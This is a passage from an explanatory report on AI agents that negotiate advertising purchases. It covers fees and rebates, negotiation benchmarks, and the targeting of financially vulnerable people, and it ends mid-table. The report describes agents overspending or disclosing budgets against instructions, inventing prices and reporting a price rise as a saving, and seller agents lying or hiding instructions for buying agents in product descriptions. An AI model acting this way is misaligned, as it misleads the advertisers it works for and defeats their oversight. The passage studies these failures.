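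Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the advertiser will have to stop a third of the way through, perhaps because it has run out of stock, and that any later ads would be worthless. It can stop without charge under B but must still pay the full $65,000 under A. On average, A would then provide only 3.9 million valid, viewable impressions that the advertiser still wants, at $16.67 per thousand, while B would still cost $14.85 per thousand.

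A 4% chance that the advertiser will stop is enough to erase A's advantage. At a CPM of $6.50, A's adjusted price is $14.44 whether or not the advertiser can cancel, so an agent that compares only adjusted prices will miss the problem. It also needs to know the cancellation terms and how likely the advertiser is to stop, both of which a good procurement manager would ask about before signing.

### Where the money goes

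ANA tracks waste and fees in a quarterly benchmark based on records of individual impressions. The latest results, for the second quarter of 2026, are in *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) by Fiducia, a technology company that helps produce the figures. Of every $100 advertisers spent, $27.20 went on transaction costs. Another $45.10, a record share, bought impressions that were measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads. Advertisers lost $10.10 to ads that were not viewable. They lost only about 10 cents to invalid traffic, so the 10% in Offer A is far above the average. Most of the remaining $17.50 went on impressions that nobody could measure.

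ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) breaks down fees for the first quarter. Among the less efficient half of advertisers, DSPs charged 8.2% of spending for their platforms and another 9.5% for data and other items, while SSPs charged 11.8%. These figures exclude agency, ad-serving and managed-service fees, so the full cost of buying is higher.

In the second quarter, the less efficient half paid a lower average CPM than the other half ($6.55 against $7.90) but more for each thousand impressions that met the quality standards ($13.80 against $11.94). This is the same pattern as in the two offers. In the first quarter, however, the less efficient half paid more on both measures, with an average CPM of $7.40 against $5.45 and a quality-adjusted price of $19.04 against $7.46. So a low CPM isn't a reliable warning sign, and an agent that simply avoided cheap ad space could also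 waste money.

These comparisons have limits. ANA sorts advertisers into halves by the share of their spending that buys good impressions, so the better half scores higher on that measure by definition. Only 66 advertisers supplied data in the first quarter. An impression that nobody could measure may still have reached someone.

Viewability is especially hard to measure on connected television, which accounted for 41.6% of the spending in the second quarter. ANA (2026) found, in an analysis released with those results, that viewability on identical supply can range from 0% to 100% depending on the measuring equipment. The furniture retailer buys streaming television, so an agent that minimised its cost per viewable impression might just pick the sellers with better measurement. The agent probably needs another measure of quality for television.

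### Spending outside framework agreements

Large buyers negotiate many of their terms in advance. For example, Irish public bodies can use centrally negotiated media discounts until December 2029 under a framework described in the Office of Government Procurement's *Media Buying Services for Public Information Notices and Recruitment Advertising*. If a council's buying agent asked a newspaper's seller agent directly for a quote, it might get the ordinary price instead of the discounted one.

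The Sociable's *Zero Friction, Zero Waste* (2026) also reports a "widespread concern" among companies that autonomous buying systems will buy through channels that default to list prices, bypassing the prices and volume rebates that agencies have spent years negotiating. The article promotes a product from the advertising software company ADvendio and gives no measured case of such a loss.

A seller's system may not recognise the buyer, because the same advertiser can appear under its own name, its agency's name or a software vendor's. Whoever sets up the account can prevent this by using AdCP's account record to identify the advertiser whose rates apply.

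Rebate thresholds are harder to account for, because the agent needs both a copy of the framework agreement and a forecast of the retailer's spending for the rest of the year, including on campaigns that other people run. In the earlier example, each euro of the last €200,000 that the furniture retailer could have spent with the broadcaster was worth 50 cents in rebate. But if the retailer had been certain to miss the threshold, that spending would have earned no rebate, and the agent would have been right to buy elsewhere.

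Losses are probably small so far because agents handle so little money. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for publishers, said its test budgets were "in the dollars", according to Digiday's *The case for and against agentic media buying*.

### Terms that serve the agency

Losing a rebate hurts the advertiser only if the advertiser would have received it. Marketing Dive explains that agencies sometimes keep the rewards for reaching a publisher's spending threshold with a client's money. In a 2016 investigation for ANA, K2 Intelligence interviewed 117 people involved in media buying, and 34 of them had direct experience of rebates, according to AdExchanger's *How They Did It*. The interviewees were not a random sample, so this doesn't show how common rebates were. Some rebates take the form of free or discounted ad space. ANA calls these "value pots"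 and says that advertisers should receive their fair share.

Suppose a publisher offers the ad space in Offer B directly for $11.00 with no rebate, which is $15.12 per thousand valid, viewable impressions. If the agency passes the 10% rebate on to the client, B is the better deal at $14.85. If the agency keeps the rebate, B costs the client $16.49, and buying directly saves about 8%. The quotes are the same in both cases, so the buying agent needs information on who gets the rebate to choose correctly.

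The same conflict of interest arises with principal media, which is ad space that an agency buys for itself, as principal, and resells to its clients. The client usually doesn't learn what the agency paid. ANA's *The Continued Acceleration of Principal Media* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 114 marketers, in which 58% said their companies had used principal media in the past year, up from 47% in the previous survey. Asked about its challenges, 90% cited uncertainty about whether the agency's recommendations served their interests, and 77% cited the loss of audit rights.

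The ANA also warns that advertisers typically give up rebates when they buy principal media. So human buyers already agree to some of the terms that people fear agents will accept, including hidden mark-ups, limited audit rights and lost rebates.

Direct dealing between agents could avoid some of these costs. Digiday reported that Omnicom, one of the largest agency groups, was testing purchases between agents to build more direct relationships with publishers and reduce the "toll" that ad technology companies charge. But Omnicom also sells principal media, and its merger with its rival IPG has greatly expanded that business, according to ANA. An agency's agent could bypass the technology companies and still favour the agency's own ad space. The case for bypassing agency deals is stronger when the advertiser controls the agent.

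Principal media can also benefit advertisers. In ANA's survey, 76% cited lower costs as a benefit. One company told ANA that principal media had outperformed its ordinary purchases in its marketing mix model, a statistical estimate of how much each kind of advertising adds to sales. Another used it to get placements in regions where its own budgets were too small, although some of the resold space was so poor that the company had to buy more elsewhere. A technology company's savings came from lower agency fees, and it could no longer tell whether its media buying was becoming more efficient.

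Bypassing an agency's terms can help or harm the client, depending on details the agent may not know. The client might also value something else the agency provides, such as access to scarce ad space later in the year. Unless the mandate settles the matter, the agent should ask before bypassing an existing agreement, even if the direct deal looks cheaper.

### Contracts for agent-led buying

Advertiser bodies don't yet seem to have published contract terms for agents that buy media. A model agreement from ISBA (2025), which represents British advertisers, comes fairly close, with terms on generative AI and on agencies' proprietary media.

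ANA's 2026 report offers more detailed clauses on principal media and other services with hidden costs. They apply to agencies, but an advertiser could adapt them for agents. The chief marketing officer and the head of marketing procurement must approve each such purchase in writing, and ANA advises against treating approval of the overall media plan as enough. The request has to list any rebates the advertiser would give up, any cancellation charges, any limits on data or access to records, and the transparent alternatives that the agency considered. If the agency buys without approval, the advertiser can refuse to pay, or pay the approved amount or the net media cost, whichever is lower. (Whether the publisher could still demand its money is a separate legal question.)

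A form like this would have exposed the commitment in Offer A, because the agent would have had to state the cancellation charges. The 4As, the US agencies' trade body, objects that ANA's model agreement is complex, one-sided and costly to administer. Agents might reduce the administrative cost by filling in the forms, but that wouldn't make the terms fairer to agencies.

Some in the industry want contracts to cover agents explicitly. Harrison wrote in *Ten Years Later, Media Transparency Is Still Broken* (June 2026) that AI trading systems were operating "with no contractual governance" and that any agency contract that doesn't cover them is already out of date. Harrison is a managing director at Ebiquity, a media consultancy that has a commercial interest because it advises advertisers on these contracts.

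Many advertisers haven't dealt with the older problems either. In an ANA survey from mid-2026, 70% of marketers had updated their agency contracts within two years (ANA, *Media Practice Reports*). But only 54% had updated them to address rebates, and another 28% didn't know whether they had (MediaPost, *10 Years Later, ANA Finds Transparency Concerns Remain Acute*, 2026). In ANA's interviews about principal media, many of the marketers whose contracts covered it didn't know the details, possibly because other departments manage those contracts. These marketers would have to ask their colleagues which rebates to protect before they could instruct an agent.

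## Why AI negotiators accept bad terms

Even when only the price is left to settle, an agent can pay much more than it needs to or buy ad space that isn't worth the price. Researchers have mostly tested AI negotiators on price alone.

### The most an advertiser should pay

Suppose an advertiser earns $40 from each new customer and expects three new customers from every 10,000 impressions. A thousand impressions then bring in $12 on average, so the advertiser gains at any CPM below $12 and loses at any CPM above it. This makes $12 its reservation price, the worst price at which a deal leaves it no worse off than walking away. If the publisher could sell the same space to someone else for $8, its own reservation price is $8.

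Economists call the range from $8 to $12 the zone of possible agreement. Any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the $4 between the two ends is the surplus that they divide. The buyer's share of it is:

(buyer's reservation price − price paid) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

A buyer that pays $11.50 per thousand impressions captures 12.5% of the surplus, and one that pays $9 captures 75%. On ten million impressions, the first buyer pays $25,000 more.

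An advertiser's budget can exceed what the impressions are worth to it. Suppose the advertiser has set aside $150,000 for ten million impressions, enough to pay a CPM of $15, but the impressions are worth only $12 per thousand. If the seller won't go below $13, no price suits both sides, so the agent should decline the deal. An agent that treats the budget as its limit will instead buy at a price between $13 and $15. At $14, the advertiser loses $2 on every thousand impressions, or $20,000 in total.

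The same agent also misjudges deals that are worth making. Paying $11.50 to a seller with a floor of $8 looks like an even split when measured against a limit of $15, but the buyer gets only an eighth of the surplus if the deal is worth $12 to it.

A reservation price can also change during a negotiation. If another publisher offers equivalent space for $10, the advertiser should no longer pay more than $10. A limit set at the start of the campaign may therefore be too high by the time the agent uses it.

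### Keeping to a stated limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five buyer budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. They told the buyer to get the lowest price it could and to reject anything over budget.

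Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.3% and Qwen2.5-14B 4.8%. The other six models did so between 0.4% and 3.0% of the time. No buyer exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so agents overspent only when they had to win a discount or walk away.

Much better models have since replaced all nine. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, most of them more recent, with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model took part in 1,800 price negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. Its opponent was a program with a hidden reservation price and fixed rules for making concessions. A separate language model put the program's decisions into words but didn't influence them. Differences in the results therefore come from the model under test, not the opponent.

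Each agent received its own reservation price as a firm limit. In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both agents' limits, so any deal counted as a false agreement. Critical violations include breaking the agent's own reservation price, naming a price outside the permitted range and taking an invalid action.

| Model | Share of surplus captured | False agreements | Critical violations |
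|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 0% | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 0% | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 0.17% | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 0% | 1.50% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 0% | 0% |
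| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 0% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3.6-Plus's false agreement rate of 0.17% comes from one negotiation out of 600, the only false agreement in the test. Critical violations were more common. Qwen3.6-Plus had them in about 37 of its 1,800 negotiations, Grok 4.20 in 27 and GLM-5.1 in 24. GLM-5.1 sometimes broke its reservation price when no deal was possible, but none of those negotiations ended in a deal. A rate of 1% or 2% is low for a test but could be expensive for a company whose agent makes thousands of purchases.

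### Working out the limit

Agents do worse when they have to calculate their own limit. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each contract set a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. The buyer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low, but the seller didn't. To find the most it should pay for 50 units, the buyer had to estimate how many it would sell.

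The researchers told both agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-tier models, and none of those between the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Among the weakest models, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only one of the three that can reason before it answers.

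GPT-4o-mini appears in all three studies. It went over budget in 0.4% of cases in Zhu and colleagues' study and made no false agreements in TERMS-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues added resale values, delivery costs and overheads to their negotiations, 32.6% of its deals lost money. Although the tasks differ in other ways too, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini can keep to a limit it is given but often can't calculate one correctly.

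In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu classified, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate the value of uncertain future sales. Media buyers face the same difficulty, since a publisher usually knows its floor price but an advertiser has to estimate how many customers the impressions will bring.

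An advertiser can avoid much of this risk by having an analyst or ordinary software calculate the reservation price and give it to the agent. The flagship models' clean record is encouraging, but the researchers gave them every figure the calculation needed. In advertising, the expected number of new customers is a guess, and even a capable model will pay too much if that guess is bad.

### Poor deals within the limit

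An agent can respect its limit and still bargain badly. Every model in TERMS-Bench except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest closing rate, at 99.9%, and the second-lowest share. If the shares from completed deals carried over to the CPM example, Claude Opus 4.6 would pay about $9.20 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro about $9.91, a difference of about $7,000 on ten million impressions. Buyers therefore learn very little from a vendor that advertises its agent's closing rate.

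GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the possible deals. It captured a smaller share of the surplus than any of the three simple rules that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, including one that moved just 1% of the remaining distance to its reservation price each round.

A large budget also seems to make agents bargain less. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the high end of the budget range than at the low end. Part of this gap probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can accept only a discounted offer. But the researchers also saw buyers with large budgets accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible.

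Buyers using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price, mostly at the highest budget. Typically, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite instructions not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller then quoted a price close to that figure. An agent can't reveal a budget it hasn't been given, so an advertiser could give its negotiating agent only a reservation price and leave the budget to the booking system.

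Software that negotiates by fixed rules can accept a price too readily, just as a language model can. IAB Tech Lab publishes code for a buying agent of this kind, and its *Negotiation* explains the agent's standard strategy. The operator sets a target CPM, a maximum CPM and the amount to concede in each round. The agent opens at the target and accepts any price at or below the maximum. In the worked example, the target is $20 and the maximum is $30. The seller comes down from $32 to $28 in one round, and the agent accepts immediately. After a $4 drop, a human buyer would probably have asked for a lower price.

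An example for the matching seller code, in IAB Tech Lab's *Negotiation Protocol*, shows how much a buyer can lose by accepting too early. The seller starts at $12 and has a floor of $8. The buyer offers $8.50, and the seller counters at $11.40. The buyer raises its offer to $10.00, and the seller counters at $10.80. The seller then accepts the buyer's third offer, $10.50. If the buyer was willing to pay up to $12, it gets 37.5% of the surplus. The standard buying agent, with its maximum set at $12, would have accepted the first counteroffer of $11.40 and got 15%.

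More patience wouldn't have brought the price down to $8. This seller's settings limit its total concessions to 15% for an agency and 20% for an advertiser, so an agency couldn't haggle below $10.20. It might gain more by buying in bulk, since the default volume discount in IAB Tech Lab's *Pricing & Access Tiers* is 5% from five million impressions and 10% from ten million. Two specialist agents that each bought five million impressions for the same campaign could get 5% off instead of the 10% available for a combined purchase.

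### What delay costs

The models that Liang and Xu tested reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint surplus. But their discounted efficiency, which also accounts for delay, was only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the theoretical benchmark.

In the experiment, a deal lost value with every extra round. If a side's patience was 0.9, for example, a deal was worth 90% of its first-round value to that side in the second round and 81% in the third. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal negotiators would have needed 1.25. The flagship models were the slowest, at 3.25 rounds, but they also achieved the most surplus before the discount for delay. They seem to have used the extra rounds to look for better contracts.

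Liang and Xu describe the measure as a stress test, since a round between two agents takes only seconds. The 66.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that an advertiser would lose a third of the value of its deals. Delay would matter more if a person had to approve every counter-offer or if popular ad space sold out in the meantime.

Patience had a much larger effect on how the two sides divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. Buyers captured 70.9% of the surplus when they were patient and sellers were impatient, but only 40.2% when the positions were reversed. Both agents knew how patient the other was, so an agent that tells a publisher its campaign has to start on Monday will probably pay more. The advertiser can instruct its agent to bargain as if it had more time than it does, although the best setting varied by model and role.

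### Sellers with better agents

A buying agent's results also depend on its opponent. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying.

The retail price probably explains much of this. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got a discount of 6.1%. Even a very poor buyer would usually have paid no more than the retail price, about 6.5% above the discounted price, while a very poor seller could give away its whole margin. In 39 negotiations that several pairings all completed, weak buyers paid roughly 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did against the same seller, and weak sellers earned between 7% and 14% less. Much ad space sells at privately negotiated prices, so a weak media-buying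 agent often has no public price to refer to and could lose much more.

More recent models show a similar advantage for the stronger side. Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 negotiate against the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 captured 52.3% of the surplus as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini captured 35.2% in that role.

General ability predicts negotiating results less reliably when the models come from different companies. In negotiations between flagship models, Gemini-3-Pro captured 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. An advertiser should probably test an agent against several models before trusting it, because a vendor's demonstration against a copy of the same model may be misleading.

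### Persuasion and false claims

Sellers can influence an agent through their wording as well as their prices. In some of the TERMS-Bench negotiations, the opponent's messages gave real clues to how willing it was to compromise. These clues should have helped the agent, but all 13 models captured less surplus when they were present. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. For four models, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly language led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their behaviour erratic. Most models did worst against an opponent that combined tough bargaining with pressuring language.

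The agents also learned little during negotiations. Over ten rounds, the leading models' estimates of the other side's position stayed about as inaccurate as at the start or got worse. An experienced human buyer would expect to learn something about a seller's lowest acceptable price from the size of its concessions.

One possible defence is to let agents exchange only numbers, but the results are mixed. When Liang and Xu removed free text, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, but the change favoured sellers for two of the Gemini models. In their messages, some agents appealed to fairness while their private reasoning was about increasing their own profit.

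A seller agent could also lie about what it is selling. It might inflate the size of an audience, invent awards or customer reviews, warn falsely about a competitor or hide instructions to the buying agent in a product description. Microsoft researchers simulated a market that included all of these tactics except inflated audiences. False claims can also appear when the seller doesn't intend to deceive. El and Zou found slightly more misrepresentation after they trained models to win sales. A buying agent should therefore check a seller's description against independent measurements, and its reservation price shouldn't depend on figures that only the seller has supplied.

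### Taking the first offer

The same simulated market revealed a weakness that sellers can exploit without lying. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one. It was supposed to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

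All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

More choice also made the results worse. When the number of search results increased from three to 100, consumer welfare (the value of what customers received minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them but didn't get better results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options have more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes the first proposal more likely to be a poor one.

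The agents did much better when the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash coming very close to the best possible result. The agents therefore seem to struggle mainly with searching and deciding when to stop, and less with comparing a few suitable offers.

One of the main attractions of a buying agent is that it can send a brief to many publishers at once. If the agent accepts the first reasonable reply, contacting 50 publishers mostly benefits the one with the fastest software. A publisher whose sales staff review each proposal would lose business even if its offer was better. Ordinary software could probably prevent most of this by holding all proposals until a deadline and ranking them by quality-adjusted cost. The experiment dates from 2025, and current models may be less likely to accept the first reasonable offer.

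### Prices that nobody quoted

A buying agent may also negotiate with figures it has made up. Language models generate plausible text, so when a negotiation requires a CPM and the model has no data, it can generate a plausible one. PPC Land reports that IAB Tech Lab found this problem in earlier versions of its own agents, which could invent a price that looked exactly like a real one when the actual price was missing from a negotiation.

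Suppose an agent can't find what the advertiser paid last year and assumes a market price of $14. An offer of $11.50 then looks like a bargain. If last year's price was $9, the agent agrees to a 28% increase by accepting, and may report it as an 18% saving.

Version 2.3 of AAMP, released in July 2026, added a field for the source of each price at every step of a negotiation. The software can stop the agent from using a price with no source, and an auditor can later use the field to trace where each number in a deal came from. The agent should also be able to report that a price is unknown. Version 2.3 also added fixed negotiation rules and checks on every process that can change a price, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising*.

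The problem mainly affects negotiated deals. PPC Land points out that other bidders set the price in an open auction, so an agent can't invent it. The agent could still invent an estimate of what the impressions are worth and bid too much.

Recording the source of a price should help an auditor catch invented figures, but it doesn't show whether the price is good or whether the advertiser's own reservation price is realistic. An agent could accurately record that a price came from an out-of-date rate card or a seller's opening offer, and still pay $11.50 for space that it could have bought for $9.

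### A real purchase at a lower price

In one of the few real trials with published results, the buyer reported paying less than usual. Digiday's *Butler/Till extends agentic media buying tests into audio with iHeartMedia* describes a four-week campaign in July and August 2026 for an unnamed US client in agriculture. The agency Butler/Till and the audio company iHeartMedia each built an agent, designing the two as a matched pair. A human planner gave the buying agent a brief, which it took to iHeartMedia's agent without an ad technology company in between. The agents bought just under $10,000 of advertising on streaming audio and podcasts.

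The agency reported a CPM 42% below the client's own benchmark for direct buying. The placements also seem to have been better. Of the podcast impressions, 48% were in unskippable mid-episode ad breaks, compared with 33% in the traditional plan. In its announcement, Butler/Till (2026) said the campaign kept access to "comparable premium inventory".

This is evidence that two agents can complete a real purchase without an obvious disaster, but only weak evidence that the buying agent negotiated well. RedTech, a trade publication, notes that the agency didn't explain how it calculated the 42%. The benchmark may come from campaigns with different formats, audiences or dates, and the podcast comparison is between actual delivery and a plan.

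The saving also looks too large to come from haggling alone. IAB Tech Lab's model seller would give an agency at most 15% off its starting price in negotiation. iHeartMedia's agent may follow different rules, but a 42% saving is more likely to come from a lower starting price, a cheaper mix of ad space or lower selling costs. iHeartMedia also had a reason to be generous, since it was launching a new way to buy its advertising and $10,000 is very little to a company of its size. A publisher could offer a human buyer the same price to attract attention.

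A more convincing trial would randomly split a campaign between an agent and a human buyer, give both the same brief and have a third party measure the results. Butler/Till has run pilots with a dozen clients, so it may be well placed to try this.

### From one price to a media deal

The simulations are probably a better guide to which models bargain well than to how much money an advertiser would lose. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 models, using price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon. The models finished in nearly the same order, and none of them made a false agreement. They were also less easily influenced by the other side's language, apparently because they could rely on a public reference price. Advertisers could give their agents prices from previous campaigns as a similar reference.

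Some of the studies' results may exaggerate the danger. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the cost checks and human approvals that surround real procurement systems, and Zhu and colleagues made little effort to improve their agents' instructions. All the models tested are older than the best ones now available. But most of the experiments had a single seller, complete information about the product and only the price to negotiate. Real campaigns are harder in all three respects, and Zhang and colleagues call negotiation over several terms an important next step.

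A seller can also lower the price and recover the money through another term, as with the non-cancellable commitment in Offer A. An advertiser can partly guard against this by calculating a separate reservation price for each version of the deal. If the right to cancel is worth $1.50 per thousand impressions, an advertiser that would pay up to $12 for space it can cancel should pay no more than $10.50 for space it can't. An $11 offer would then be acceptable with the right to cancel but a loss without it, and no test of price bargaining would detect that loss.

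## When targeting exploits vulnerable people

A buying agent can negotiate well and sign sensible contracts but still do harm through the people it chooses to reach. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent looks for "people about to furnish a home" and settles on households behind on their bills, because they respond well to offers of a sofa with nothing to pay until spring. Nobody told it to target these households, and some will take on debt they can't afford. Whether this is exploitation depends on what makes a person vulnerable and on what the offer does to them.

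### Who counts as vulnerable

Older consumer law treats vulnerability as a lasting trait. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 gives extra protection to people vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Debt, redundancy and bereavement aren't on that list, although they can affect a person's judgement just as badly.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders in the UK, instead describes a vulnerable customer in its 2021 guidance as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. It lists four causes: poor health, life events such as losing a job, little capacity to absorb a financial or emotional shock, and limited skills or confidence with money. By this measure, 27.7 million adults in the UK, more than half, were vulnerable in October 2020.

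Software that selects audiences can exclude people by age more reliably than by financial distress, which can change quickly. An advertiser can exclude people over 80 with one setting, and the setting will still be right next month. But someone who loses a job in January and finds another in April may stay in a "financially stretched" segment until summer, while someone who lost a job last week isn't in it yet. A list of people to avoid will therefore tend to miss the newly distressed, who may be the easiest to exploit.

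A definition that covers half the population also can't serve as a list of people to exclude. A person may be vulnerable to some offers and not others. An engineer who has just lost a job, for example, may be an easy target for an expensive loan but no more susceptible than anyone else to an ad for shoes. A workable definition for advertising is that a person is vulnerable to an offer if their condition or circumstances make them much worse at judging or refusing it, or make a bad choice much more harmful.

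Some researchers attribute part of the problem to the seller. A company that holds detailed data about people and controls what they see can find a weak moment in almost anyone's life. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) proposed that EU law treat exploiting this "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care that traders owe consumers. This would protect people who belong to no recognised vulnerable group, but regulators would find it harder to say where ordinary personalised advertising ends and exploitation begins.

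### Reaching people and exploiting them

Many good campaigns have to reach people in trouble, so targeting vulnerable people isn't proof of wrongdoing. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a way that harms the vulnerable person or someone else.

A campaign is exploitative when it works because people are vulnerable and makes money by prolonging or deepening their difficulties rather than relieving them.

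| Advertiser | Does the campaign work because of the vulnerability? | Does the offer profit from it or relieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-advice charity | Yes | Relieves it |
| Energy supplier with a hardship tariff | Yes | Relieves it |
| Discount grocer | Partly | Relieves it slightly |
| High-cost lender | Usually | Often profits from it |
| Betting company | For some customers | Profits from it when they can't stop |

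The debt-advice charity and the energy supplier both want to reach people who can't pay their bills. The supplier may save money too, since customers on a tariff they can afford are less likely to default, but that saving comes from improving the customer's situation. A ban on targeting people in debt would block both campaigns.

The discount grocer probably gets a better response from people who are short of money. But its offer also appeals to people who simply like low prices, and cheaper groceries leave a struggling household slightly better off.

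The high-cost lender is harder to judge. UK rules cap the cost of short-term loans at 0.8% of the sum per day and limit total charges to the amount borrowed. On a £300 loan, a borrower who repays after 30 days pays at most £72 in interest and fees. One who falls behind can pay £300, so the lender can earn about four times as much from that borrower, as long as it eventually collects. But someone who borrows £300 to repair the car they drive to work, and repays it from their next wage, may be much better off. Whether the targeting is exploitative depends on what usually happens to the customers a campaign brings in.

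For the betting company, the answer depends on who sees the ad. An ad for a free bet may be harmless entertainment for someone who stakes £5 on a Saturday match. But when the same ad is shown to someone chasing last night's losses, it works because that person can't easily stop, and the company profits if they carry on. The test has to be applied to the offer and the audience together, because approving the advertiser or the ad alone would miss this difference.

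An agent usually can't answer the question about profit and relief by itself. It can see who clicked and who bought, but missed repayments appear months later in a different system. Unless someone links the repayment records to the ad data, the agent can't tell a borrower who defaulted from one who repaid on time, and it counts both as equally good results.

### How financial stress becomes selectable

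Advertisers usually can't look up a stranger's bank balance, and in the United States the Fair Credit Reporting Act broadly limits the use of individual credit files for marketing to genuine offers of credit or insurance. The credit bureau Equifax sold lists of people who were late with their mortgage payments. In 2012 Equifax and companies that bought and resold the lists paid nearly $1.6 million to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

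Data brokers compile and sell information about people they often have no dealings with. They can get a similar result from less restricted data by combining purchases, survey answers, public records and browsing with average credit figures for small neighbourhoods. A statistical model then estimates which households are short of money. The broker names the group, matches it to email addresses or device identifiers, and offers it through advertising platforms, where buyers see its name, size and price.

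Data brokers' early labels were blunt. In December 2013, staff of the US Senate's commerce committee published a review of the industry, which was selling consumer lists with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". The staff pointed out that such lists would appeal to companies selling high-cost loans. A May 2014 FTC report on nine brokers described segments called "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", which had high concentrations of low-income Latino and African American consumers. An advertiser that chose one of these segments for financial reasons would also have been selecting by ethnicity, perhaps without realising it.

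A decade after the Senate review, the trade had become much larger and more detailed. In June 2023 The Markup, a US news organisation, analysed a list of more than 650,000 segments from Xandr, an advertising marketplace owned by Microsoft. The segments came from 93 data suppliers and covered health, money and state of mind, including people labelled as prone to depression. The list dated from 2021, so it is evidence of what was for sale then. Normally only customers can see such catalogues, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many of the labels have since been removed.

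Advertisers also depend less on ready-made labels than they used to. By August 2025, 51% of agencies and 35% of publishers were using AI to build segments, according to the *AI Governance and Risk Management Playbook* (2025) from IAB, the US trade body for online advertising. IAB warns that these tools can produce segments that reveal a person's emotional state, race or gender even if no sensitive information went into them. It advises companies to check whether their segment names reveal anything sensitive. That check would have caught "Credit Crunched", but it would miss a segment called "flexible payment seekers" that contains nearly the same households. A buying agent asked to find "people who would value spreading the cost" could easily choose that segment.

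Most new restrictions apply to personal data in general. About twenty US states have comprehensive privacy laws, which usually let people opt out of targeted advertising. Since August 2026, California has required data brokers to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. Both depend on the individual making a request, and someone dealing with an eviction is unlikely to make that a priority. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in December 2024 to bring more data brokers under the credit reporting law, which would have restricted the sale of information about people's income and credit. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

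### Which rules depend on intent

An agent optimising a campaign can end up targeting people in financial trouble even though nobody chose to target them. A law that punishes only deliberate targeting might never apply here. Most of the main rules are based on the targeting's effects, but several also depend on what the company knew or should have foreseen.

| Rule | What it restricts | Is intent needed? |
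|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | AI that exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation and causes significant harm | No, though awareness can matter if the harm comes from unintended bias |
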